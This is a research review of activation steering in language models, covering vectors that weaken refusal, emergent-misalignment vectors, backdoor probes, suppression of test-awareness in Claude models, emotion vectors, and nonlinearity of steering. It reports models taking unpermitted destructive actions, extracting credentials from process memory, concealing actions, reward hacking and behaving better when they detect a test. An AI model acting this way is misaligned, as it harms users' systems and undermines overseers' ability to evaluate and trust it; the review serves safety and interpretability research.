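In a hypothetical example, a model opens with a refusal 98 percent of the time. It gives harmful help in 1 percent of cases after a refusing opening and in 90 percent after any other opening. The total chance of harmful help is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 3 percent. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 60 percent and leaves the other two rates unchanged, the total rises to 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.90, or about 37 percent.

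To look for this effect, the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of existing answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and the difference then shrank and levelled off. This fits the explanation, but many vectors might produce the same pattern, because later tokens depend heavily on the ones before them, which limits how much a vector can change the predictions. A stronger test would be to steer only the later tokens and check whether the model still refused.

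Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, 61 percent of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58 percent with the JSON vector. Such maps distort distances, and these percentages are a poor guide to behaviour. By the second judge's scores, the compliance vector lowered Llama 3's refusals by 56 points and the JSON vector lowered them by only 3.

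The first-token explanation is compatible with overlap. Overlap concerns the push at the steered layer, and the first-token explanation describes how a modest push there could change a whole answer.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models with random directions, which have no intended meaning. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon H1 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 percent, and SAE features for harmless concepts had a comparable effect. An earlier version gave a range of 2 to 27 percent and found that SAE features raised compliance slightly more than random directions did. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish did not inflate these rates.

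Overlap with the refusal direction seems an unlikely cause here. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, so a random vector of length 10 would move the activation only about 0.16 units along the refusal direction, and half of all random vectors would move it towards refusal.

But the random vectors in this study were about as long as the activations or longer. A random vector of length 128 would typically move the activation 128/64 = 2 units along the refusal direction, as much as the vector of length 10 in the earlier example. This shift may still matter even though the random vector's cosine similarity with that direction is tiny.

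The pattern across requests is harder to explain by overlap. If refusal depended on one threshold along one direction, a vector that overcame a firm refusal should also overcome all the weaker ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency like this. Hundreds of the 1,000 SAE features they tested made Llama 3.1 8B comply with at least five of 100 harmful requests, but none worked on half of them. A feature that worked on one request was often hardly more likely than average to work on another, even in the same category of harm. One of the most effective features was labeled "brand identity", so labels would not have identified the dangerous ones.

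In most models, vectors that combined several random directions weakened refusal on a much wider range of requests than the individual directions did, which is some evidence of a shared cause. Combining vectors cancels what is unique to each and keeps what they have in common, so the individual directions may have contained a small shared component that weakened refusal, along with larger effects that depended on the request.

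The later layers could be causing those larger effects. Azizi and colleagues found that a CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5 7B weakened it until they removed the directions to which the later layers responded too strongly. The vector presumably had a positive overlap with the refusal direction, so its failure suggests that a vector's other components can outweigh that overlap.

### A vector that affects many kinds of request

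Some vectors do weaken refusal across very different requests. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to write insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues then averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts, and steered the original model with the result.

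The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, and gave them more often than the fine-tuned model in eight. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also increased harmful answers. Stronger steering first raised the rate of coherent harmful answers, then lowered it as the text broke down.

This conflicts with the poor transfer that Korznikov and colleagues found, most likely because the vectors came from different sources. Fine-tuning had already changed the model's behaviour on many topics, so a vector that captured this change would also have broad effects. A random direction or a feature for brand identity has no comparable link to refusal in general.

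The experiment also offers some support for the first-token explanation. Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first tokens of each answer, and the model went on to write harmful text. However, later tokens could also attend to the prompt's altered activations, so the opening words may not have been the only influence.

### Which other behaviours move

Refusal is one of many behaviours that a vector can change by accident. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used 17 datasets to compare five steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models towards harmful answers, less hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements) or less bias, and then measured the changes on datasets outside the target:

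entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without)²]

Here n is the number of those datasets. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one score moves by 20 points and three stay the same, the entanglement is 10, but if all four move by 5 points, it is 5. Improvements count as much as losses, so the measure shows how much a vector changed other scores, whether or not the changes were harmful.

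Whatever the target, the largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, and in moral and political judgements. Reasoning was the most stable, with entanglement below 2 percent. This is a problem for developers who check a vector only on standard reasoning tests, which cover the abilities that steering is least likely to disturb.

Steering towards harmful answers consistently made social behaviour worse, with the models becoming more sycophantic and doing more to prolong conversations. Other effects varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on explicit bias and everyday morality, while Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on either. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

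The side effects also varied between vectors with the same purpose. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAA and a principal-component method both reduced unsupported factual claims, but the CAA vector made the model contradict the provided text more often, while the other vector made it do so less often. Some side effects must therefore come from how a method constructs or applies its vector. They can't all come from a fixed link between two concepts in the model, like the one Durmus and colleagues found between opinions on abortion and immigration.

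### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering tries to limit the damage by adding a vector only when the input's activation resembles that of a chosen kind of input. Siu and colleagues compared it with their standard procedure, which rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, and with a version that left out this filter. Entanglement rose sharply without the filter, often more than doubling.

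For harmful answers, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the filter, and its entanglement was closer to the standard level. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than both alternatives, with only slightly more entanglement. It did poorly for bias. The researchers think this is because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions they had used to set the condition, so the steering switched on too often.

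Conditional steering limits which inputs a vector is applied to, but it doesn't change the vector's effect on those inputs. Conditional steering against hallucination still made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgements.

Conditional steering might suit compliance vectors better, because a developer wants them to act only on harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues took their compliance vector from a method designed for conditional use but applied it to every request. They found that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy at every layer, so a developer could use one to switch the vector off for harmful requests. How much this would help against an attacker depends on whether the classifier recognises disguised harmful requests.

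## Emotion, test-awareness and backdoor vectors outside the setting they came from

Researchers usually derive steering vectors from short, artificial texts, but the behaviour they want to change occurs in other settings. Tan and colleagues found that most of their vectors still worked after they added an instruction to the prompt, but the model was answering the same multiple-choice questions with and without the instruction. Several experiments in 2026 tested vectors in settings that differed much more from the original ones.

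| Vector | Text behind the vector | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Descriptions of a risk-taking person | Card and balloon games |
| Backdoor | Six questions from earlier work on detecting backdoors | Other models with hidden triggers |
| Test-awareness | Short prompts that do or don't describe a test | Long simulated conversations |
| Emotion | Stories about characters who feel the emotion | Coding sessions |

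A disappointing result in the new setting shows a failure of transfer only if the vector works in a setting close to the one it came from, and its effect in the new setting is no larger than that of control vectors with no relevant meaning. Controls are needed because steering can change behaviour whatever the vector is supposed to mean. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' random directions made models comply with harmful requests.

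### What a model says about risk and what it does

The clearest failure of transfer comes from a Caltech-led study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). It steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the models' self-reports with their choices. The self-reports came from two human psychology questionnaires, one on broad personality and one on willingness to take risks. To measure choices, the study used two games, one with cards to turn over and one with a balloon to pump up, in which a player decides how far to pursue a reward at the risk of a loss.

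They applied each vector in both directions and measured the difference:

swing = result with +αv − result with −αv

They also steered each model with eight random directions, and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random directions' swings. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random directions' average, in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects in these standard deviations.

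| Source of the vector | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires but in none of 40 on the games, where they had no reliable effect even at eight times the standard strength. Eight random directions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the medians of 0.7 and 0.4 are so far below 3.5 that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

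The vectors from the model's own choices also transferred poorly. They had by far the largest effect on the game they came from but kept only 7 percent of it on the other game, so they mostly captured something specific to cards or to balloons.

Vectors from instructions seemed to be the exception, because they changed both choices and answers. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that a vector from an instruction like "Flip as many cards as possible" also steers toward large quantities. They built 12 directions for such surface cues and removed them from the vectors. This left 32 percent of the effect on choices, and according to their summary, what remained did not pass the threshold at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 percent of their effect after the same treatment.

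The vectors that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers. Removing from one group any component along the other left 92 to 102 percent of the first group's effect. The researchers could therefore control choices and answers separately. When they added one vector of each kind, choices and answers moved together in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases, so a model could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

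These models may have no general tendency towards risk that a vector could capture. People's risk-taking also varies a lot from one area of life to another. If the models have no such tendency, a vector made from descriptions kept its meaning, which was only "describes itself as a risk-taker", and the mistake was to expect it to do more. Either way, a developer who relied on the questionnaire would be wrong about the model's choices.

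The study covers one trait in four fairly small models, but it raises a doubt about the persona vectors that Tan and colleagues and Braun tested. Most of those tests were more like a questionnaire than a game, because they asked a model what it would do or what it was like. Some vectors that did well on them may have little effect on what a model does on a real task.

### A backdoor probe that could not switch backdoors off

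A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a code word. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off by steering. They were worried about open models from which somebody has removed the refusal direction. Such models are usually called "abliterated", and more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and the edit changes the weights, so it is hard to tell whether someone also added a backdoor at the same time.

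Harabor and colleagues tested 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They derived a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to build a probe for detecting backdoored models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

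The result needs the random directions as a control, because steering strongly enough in any direction can stop a backdoor by ruining the model's output. Without them, a researcher might have credited the probe direction with whatever reduction it produced.

A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, which makes it less likely that the probe direction failed simply because steering can't affect backdoors. The trigger direction isn't a practical remedy, because a user worried about a hidden backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

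That leaves two explanations. The direction may not mean the same thing in these models as in the ones Anthropic studied, or it may still detect backdoors without controlling them, like many of the SAE features that Arad and colleagues tested. The steering results fit both, so I would not treat them as proof of either. If the same probe detects the backdoors in these 16 models, the problem is that detection doesn't give control. If it doesn't detect them, a failure of transfer is more likely.

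Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice test depends on one token, while errors accumulate over the length of a written answer. If steering spoiled 1 percent of tokens at random, a one-letter answer would be unaffected 99 percent of the time, but a 200-token answer would be unaffected only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent of the time.

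### Suppressing the idea of a test

Developers test models for bad behaviour before release, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic tries to measure this effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April only to selected partners, describes the method.

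Anthropic made three vectors from pairs of prompts that a program had generated. One contrasted prompts in which an agent recognises that it is being tested with similar prompts in which it doesn't. The others did the same for monitoring and for agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Anthropic then subtracted a vector at every layer l:

h′ₗ = hₗ − 0.1 × c × vₗ

Here c is a single scaling factor, chosen so that a steering vector at strength 1 would match the average length of an activation in the middle layer. The strength used is 0.1, which was roughly the highest at which broken output stayed negligible in Mythos Preview.

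Anthropic made control vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic calls these vectors random, but unlike the random directions in the risk-taking study, each reflects a real, though irrelevant, difference in meaning. They may be a tougher comparison, since later layers probably respond more to differences that occur in real text than to noise.

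The tests were simulated conversations in which another model played the user and supplied any tool results. Suppressing each of the three vectors made an early version of Mythos Preview mention less often that it was being tested, and moderately increased its bad behaviour. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, which supports the view that the meaning of the three vectors mattered.

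The results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) used the same strength and two of the same kinds of vector, but the third came from a single pair of sentences, one of which described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". Suppressing the vectors again reduced mentions of testing and increased bad behaviour. This time, however, the control vectors had the same two effects, though usually smaller. One control reduced mentions of testing about as much as the real vectors did.

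Suppose that suppressing a test vector raises a score for bad behaviour by 0.5, while suppressing control vectors raises it by 0.3 on average. Only 0.2 of the rise can then be due to the idea of a test, and if the controls vary widely, even that may be chance. In Opus 4.8, at least one control reduced mentions of testing as much as the test vectors did, so the drop is weak evidence that the test vectors removed the model's awareness of a test.

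Every steering direction tried also made Opus 4.8's output worse. The monitoring vector made it much worse, and Anthropic left one control out of its comparison of output quality because the damage from that control was extreme. A better control would damage the output as much as the vector under test, since matching strength alone does not make the comparison fair.

Suppressing test-awareness mainly made earlier models comply with requests they normally refuse. Opus 4.8 also became more deceptive and left out more important information, and its final answer often ignored a problem it had identified in its reasoning. Anthropic tentatively suggests that awareness of a test modestly increases honesty and thoroughness. But a model whose output has been damaged might also leave things out and fail to act on its own reasoning. The test vectors had a larger effect than most controls, which suggests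 that damage doesn't fully explain the change.

It is also unclear whether the vectors transfer from short prompts to long conversations. Anthropic tested how well the vectors could tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. When the simulation was modelled on a real session, about 30 percent of the simulated transcripts scored no higher than the typical real session. With a useless detector, that figure would be 50 percent, so the vectors picked up some difference, but not reliably. The vectors may miss test-awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or the simulations may have been realistic enough that there was little awareness to detect.

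For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made another detector from prompts that openly described a test. Its scores agreed only weakly with those of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. Since the verbalizer can invent details, the weak agreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

The vectors may therefore fail to transfer here, though this has not been shown, and such a failure would change the safety conclusion. A small increase in bad behaviour is reassuring if the vectors remove all awareness of a test, but if they remove only the part that resembles the sentence "this is a test", the model could behave considerably worse outside tests than the experiment suggests.

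### Positive emotions and destructive actions

The emotion vectors in the Mythos Preview card had a more surprising effect. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had taken a hard-to-undo action without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Anthropic then cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue many times, with and without steering.

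Adding vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model pause to reason less often and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and cautious, analytical and perfectionist personalities had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it think first, which usually leads it to notice the risks.

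Anthropic shows the sizes of these effects in a chart but doesn't give the numbers. Each bar is the rate when adding a vector minus the rate when subtracting it. This cancels any disturbance that is the same in both directions, so it partly substitutes for a control. But a random vector can also have opposite effects when added and subtracted, and Anthropic doesn't describe testing random vectors here. It also chose these groups of vectors from a large panel because their effects were reliable, so some of their apparent strength may come from selection.

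In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to reason, and negative ones were less active. This independent evidence makes it unlikely that the pattern is just an accident of steering.

On Anthropic's account, the vector's effect does transfer, because the vector still makes the model more relaxed, and a relaxed model checks less. The broken assumption would then be that calm can be increased without also increasing carelessness. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different account. Stories about an emotion also describe situations that go with it, so a "peaceful" vector may partly represent a person with no obstacles ahead. In a coding session, adding that vector could have the same effect as telling the model to carry on.

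Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism a personality trait, yet both made the model more careful. This makes sense if both suggest a situation that calls for care. The direction of the effect also seems to depend on the behaviour. In earlier Anthropic work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding a "desperation" vector increased reward hacking (gaming the test for a task instead of doing the task) without any visible desperation in the output. Subtracting a "calm" vector also increased it, but the text was visibly agitated. Calm thus appears to protect against one kind of bad behaviour and encourage another, although the two results come from different models.

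Peiris argues that the emotion account becomes hard to refute if its defenders can reply that different emotions have different effects, and proposes checking the emotion vectors on sessions in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported only SAE features and verbalizer descriptions for those sessions. If the emotion vectors did not change while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour.

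That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't settle what the vectors represent, because concealment might simply involve no emotion. A more direct test would separate emotion from situation in the stories, for instance by putting calm characters in desperate circumstances, and then steer coding sessions with the new vectors. If calmness alone still increased destructive actions, that would support Anthropic's account. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to read the emotion results as either a failure of transfer or a side effect of real calm.

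### A feature for unsafe code that led to refusals

In one coding session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

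Amplifying this feature strongly reduced the searching, at strengths well below those that damaged the output. The model often called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but here the model never considered looking for credentials and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, for which Anthropic gives no data, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it.

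Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. Some invented numbers show how this could make the effect change direction:

| Steering | Model considers the act | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries out the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature turned down | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| None | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% |

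The act becomes more likely as long as the idea spreads faster than the refusals, and less likely once refusals take over.

In support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the overlap is small: the top three have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature. Vectors for similar emotions also tend to point in similar directions, so the ten matches are not independent evidence. A better test would be to remove the emotional component from the feature and steer again. When Li and colleagues did this with the refusal direction, most of the effect remained.

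Transfer is probably not the problem in this case, because the feature was already active in the session where Anthropic amplified it. The feature detected risky behaviour, but amplifying it did not increase that behaviour. Steering strength can change a vector's effect in open models too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector to steer towards a different task at each of four coefficients.

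## One vector that produces four behaviours at four strengths

Hewitt's vector produces a different behaviour at each of four coefficients, which change only its size. In a companion experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Both results conflict with the assumption of linearity.

### Two claims about directions

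Hewitt tested two claims from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, intensity as scaling, is that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is stronger or the model is more confident that it is present. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter for a text that is only probably about Monday than for one that clearly is. The second, composition as addition, is that a model represents "feedback in an informal style" by adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informal style.

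Scaling a vector is assumed to change only the intensity of its effect. The vector that performs four tasks contradicts this, because increasing its strength produces a different behaviour instead of a stronger version of the same one. The pair of vectors contradicts a second assumption, that adding vectors combines their effects.

Both experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals. One task was to write answers that a language model would judge negative in sentiment, for instance when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because the answers tend to be slightly positive anyway.

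Hewitt did not make these vectors by subtracting averages. Gradient descent adjusted the numbers in each vector step by step to improve a "KL-regularized likelihood". An objective of this kind typically has the form

loss = −log P(wanted answer with steering) + β × KL(steered predictions, unsteered predictions)

The first term falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term discourages changes that the task doesn't need. β sets the balance between the two terms.

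### How one direction can carry several behaviours

Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why steering is not linear even though every layer only adds to the residual stream. If a researcher adds v after layer 13, the activation at layer 20 is not the old activation plus v, because the layers in between respond to the change, and their MLPs and normalisation steps are nonlinear.

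A small example shows what nonlinear layers can do with a single direction. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and let t be the distance that steering has moved the activation along v. Three ReLU units can compute

s(t) = ReLU(t) − 2 × ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)

This is 0 at t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 1, and returns to 0 from t = 2 onwards. Three more units could do the same around t = 3. If the first group promotes gloomy answers and the second promotes answers in French, a coefficient of 1 produces gloomy answers and a coefficient of 3 produces French ones.

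But nonlinear layers aren't strictly necessary for results like Hewitt's. Suppose three behaviours exclude one another, and the model shows whichever has the highest score. These invented numbers are changes in the scores, which all start at zero:

| Vector added | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | Behaviour C | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +3 | −3 | +2 | A |
| v₂ | −3 | +3 | +2 | B |
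| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | +4 | C |

The last row is exactly the sum of the two above it, so the effects on the scores add, but the combination produces an unrelated behaviour. Competition between behaviours can also make a single vector switch tasks as it gets stronger, if one behaviour starts with a low score but its score rises faster than the others.

Linearity could therefore still hold if Hewitt's vectors are mixtures of several concepts and the concepts themselves add. The scores would help test this explanation, which would fail if C hardly moved under v₁ or v₂ alone but jumped under their sum. Even if the explanation is correct, a developer who knew only that v₁ gives A and v₂ gives B would have predicted the wrong result.

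### Trained vectors and vectors from text

An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors behave strangely because Hewitt trained them to. A vector for a model like Llama 2 7B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is plenty to fit four behaviours at once. If this is right, the experiments show what is possible in a network but provide little evidence about vectors that come from ordinary text.

Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means or an SAE feature more natural than a trained vector. An average of activations is an odd object too, and trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would need to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Dunefsky and Cohan offer some support for taking trained vectors seriously. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, they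 trained each vector on a single example and found that the vectors could control safety-relevant behaviour more generally, so gradient descent doesn't only find tricks that work on the training text.

That reply is only partly convincing. A vector can steer very well and still be atypical of what the model produces on its own. The objection can also be about just the vectors that CAA produces, which requires no theory of naturalness, because researchers can count how often those vectors change meaning with strength.

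The results so far show irregular responses, but nothing as dramatic as four tasks in one vector. Tan and colleagues found many inputs on which the effect was far from linear, and a feature in Claude Mythos Preview reversed its effect as Anthropic increased its strength.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. This is the weak version of the hypothesis, which *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes from the strong version. But Hewitt advises researchers not to rely on linearity, to expect a network to respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and to focus on strong evaluations. The counterexamples are enough to support this advice, but not to show that commonly used steering vectors behave the same way. Showing that would require a survey of vectors made from text.

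### What linear storage leaves open

The hypothesis also combines claims when one can be true without another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation (the activation contains each feature as a linear component) from linear accessibility (a linear readout can recover it). Neither describes how later layers use the feature, so neither rules out Hewitt's results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also formalize the hypothesis in more than one way and connect these versions to probing and steering.

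Recent evidence for simple structure is strong. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved facts between 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took one model's activation at the word "France", rotated it, multiplied it by a single number, and substituted it for another model's activation at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". A successful transfer changed the second model's answer from Berlin to Paris.

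The median success rate was 41 percent, compared with 55 percent with the second model's own activation for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better. Passing through a third model kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy, and a rotation that used only 256 dimensions per model kept 74 percent.

A rotation preserves every angle, so these models must arrange at least some of their facts in much the same way. This is compatible with Hewitt's results because Cheng and colleagues replaced one activation with another that came from real text, whereas a steering vector can produce an activation that no text would. Their experiment didn't test whether doubling the strength of "France" in an activation is meaningful.

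### Adding vectors for several behaviours

Researchers already knew that steering for two behaviours at once was difficult. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who found that merging the vectors for several behaviours into one mostly failed, while adding them separately at different places in the model at the same time looked more promising.

Two vectors can fail in combination even when their effects add. If one raises A by 3 and lowers B by 2, and the other raises B by 3 and lowers A by 2, their sum raises each by only 1. The combined vector is weak because the two concepts are entangled. To test linearity, a researcher has to compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects.

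Adding vectors has also worked in some cases. In *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, a forum post, the three best vectors for one concept worked on different prompts, and their average did better than any of them. However, averaging three vectors for the same concept is easier than combining vectors for different concepts.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors into components. They trained a small SAE on the differences between matched activations, so that it rebuilt each difference as a sum of a few basis vectors. One steering vector, made by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones, contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

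That is what we would expect if the effects add, and it supports the view that a difference of means is often a mixture. However, language-model judges had first discarded basis vectors whose effects were unclear or overlapped with others, so the result applies to the components that separated well.

Another option is to give up fixed vectors. *Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions* introduces K-steering, which uses a trained classifier to compute a push towards several labels at once. The steered models' answers combined several conversational tones, according to a classifier's scores and the developers' own reading.

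### Different vectors with the same effect

Hewitt's experiments show one direction with several effects. The reverse can also happen, and it makes it risky to infer from a vector's effect what the vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation for a small push:

change in the output scores ≈ αJv

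J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each output score and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that score changes as that number increases. If Jn = 0, the vector n is in the null space of J, and adding any multiple of n to v leaves the output unchanged in this linear approximation.

Take a model with three numbers in its activation and two output scores:

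| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The vector v = (2, 1, 0) raises the scores by 2 and 1. The vector n = (1, 1, −1) changes neither score, because its parts cancel in both rows. Subtracting 2n from v therefore gives a vector, w = (0, −1, 2), that also raises the scores by 2 and 1. The vectors v and w are equally long but point slightly away from each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.2. If the first number stood for formality, only v would seem to add formality.

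By non-identifiability, Venkatesh and Kurapath mean that you can't determine from the output which of these vectors is the "real" one. They stress that steering still works, but that there is a limit to what its success reveals about the model's representations.

The mathematics covers less than the paper's title suggests, because it holds only for small pushes and J changes from one prompt to the next. If the first row of the table is (1, 0, 0) on another prompt, v still raises the scores by 2 and 1, but w raises them by 0 and 1. An addition stays hidden only if it lies in the null space for every prompt, and the proof relies on this without establishing it. A real vocabulary also has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J may have no exact null space, only directions that change the output slightly.

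### What the experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding random directions at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a later test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' high variance, but a difference measured in standard deviations already accounts for that variance.

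When the additions were as long as the steering vector, they moved the logits by 54 to 105 percent as much as steering had. The paper emphasises that this shift was 27 to 53 percent smaller than the one caused by replacing the steering vector with a random vector, but replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect. If all these vectors moved the logits by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the ratio of the two shifts would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without a null space. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is somewhat better evidence that its output is less sensitive to the added directions.

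The researchers also did not measure the null space of J. They looked for directions in which activations barely varied over 200 prompts, and reported that these made up 94 percent of the space in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen. (Their own formula gives about 99 and 93 percent.) But the model does not necessarily ignore a direction just because activations barely vary in it. And if each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could only vary in fewer than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of the model.

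The experiments do support the more practical point that very different vectors can get similar scores on one trait while changing the rest of the output. For example, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports hundreds of vectors that make Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat write code, each at right angles to all the others, in a space of only 2,048 dimensions.

A shared component could explain part of this, but it would have to be tiny. If 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length all had the same first-order effect, each would need to be at least √800 (about 28) times as long as the shortest vector with that effect. It seems more likely that many different changes to the output lead a model to write code.

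### Reading a concept off a vector

The same examples and recipe always give the same CAA vector, so the vector is not arbitrary. But even if adding v makes the model polite, v may not be how the model represents politeness. Likewise, a low cosine similarity between two vectors does not show that they do different things.

A further requirement can single out one vector. In the example, (1, 0, 1) is the shortest vector that raises the scores by 2 and 1. But the researcher chose to look for the shortest vector, and the one the model uses may be longer. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest constraints such as sparsity or independence but have not tested them.

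Directional ablation can sometimes tell such vectors apart, even though they are indistinguishable when added, because the amount it subtracts depends on the whole vector, including any part in the null space. For the activation h = (1, 1, 0), both output scores in the example start at 1. Ablating v lowers them to −0.2 and 0.4, while ablating w raises them to 1.4 and 1.2.

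## Models that recover from steering in mid-answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a model that sometimes corrects the effects of steering, which breaks the assumption that models respond to it passively. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while amplifying an SAE feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability, although the steering continued to the end and the explanation included a stray reference to optics. They call such recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

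### How often it happens

The experiment asked a model 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering it with features unrelated to the question. A second language model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. An answer counted as a recovery if it contained at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first.

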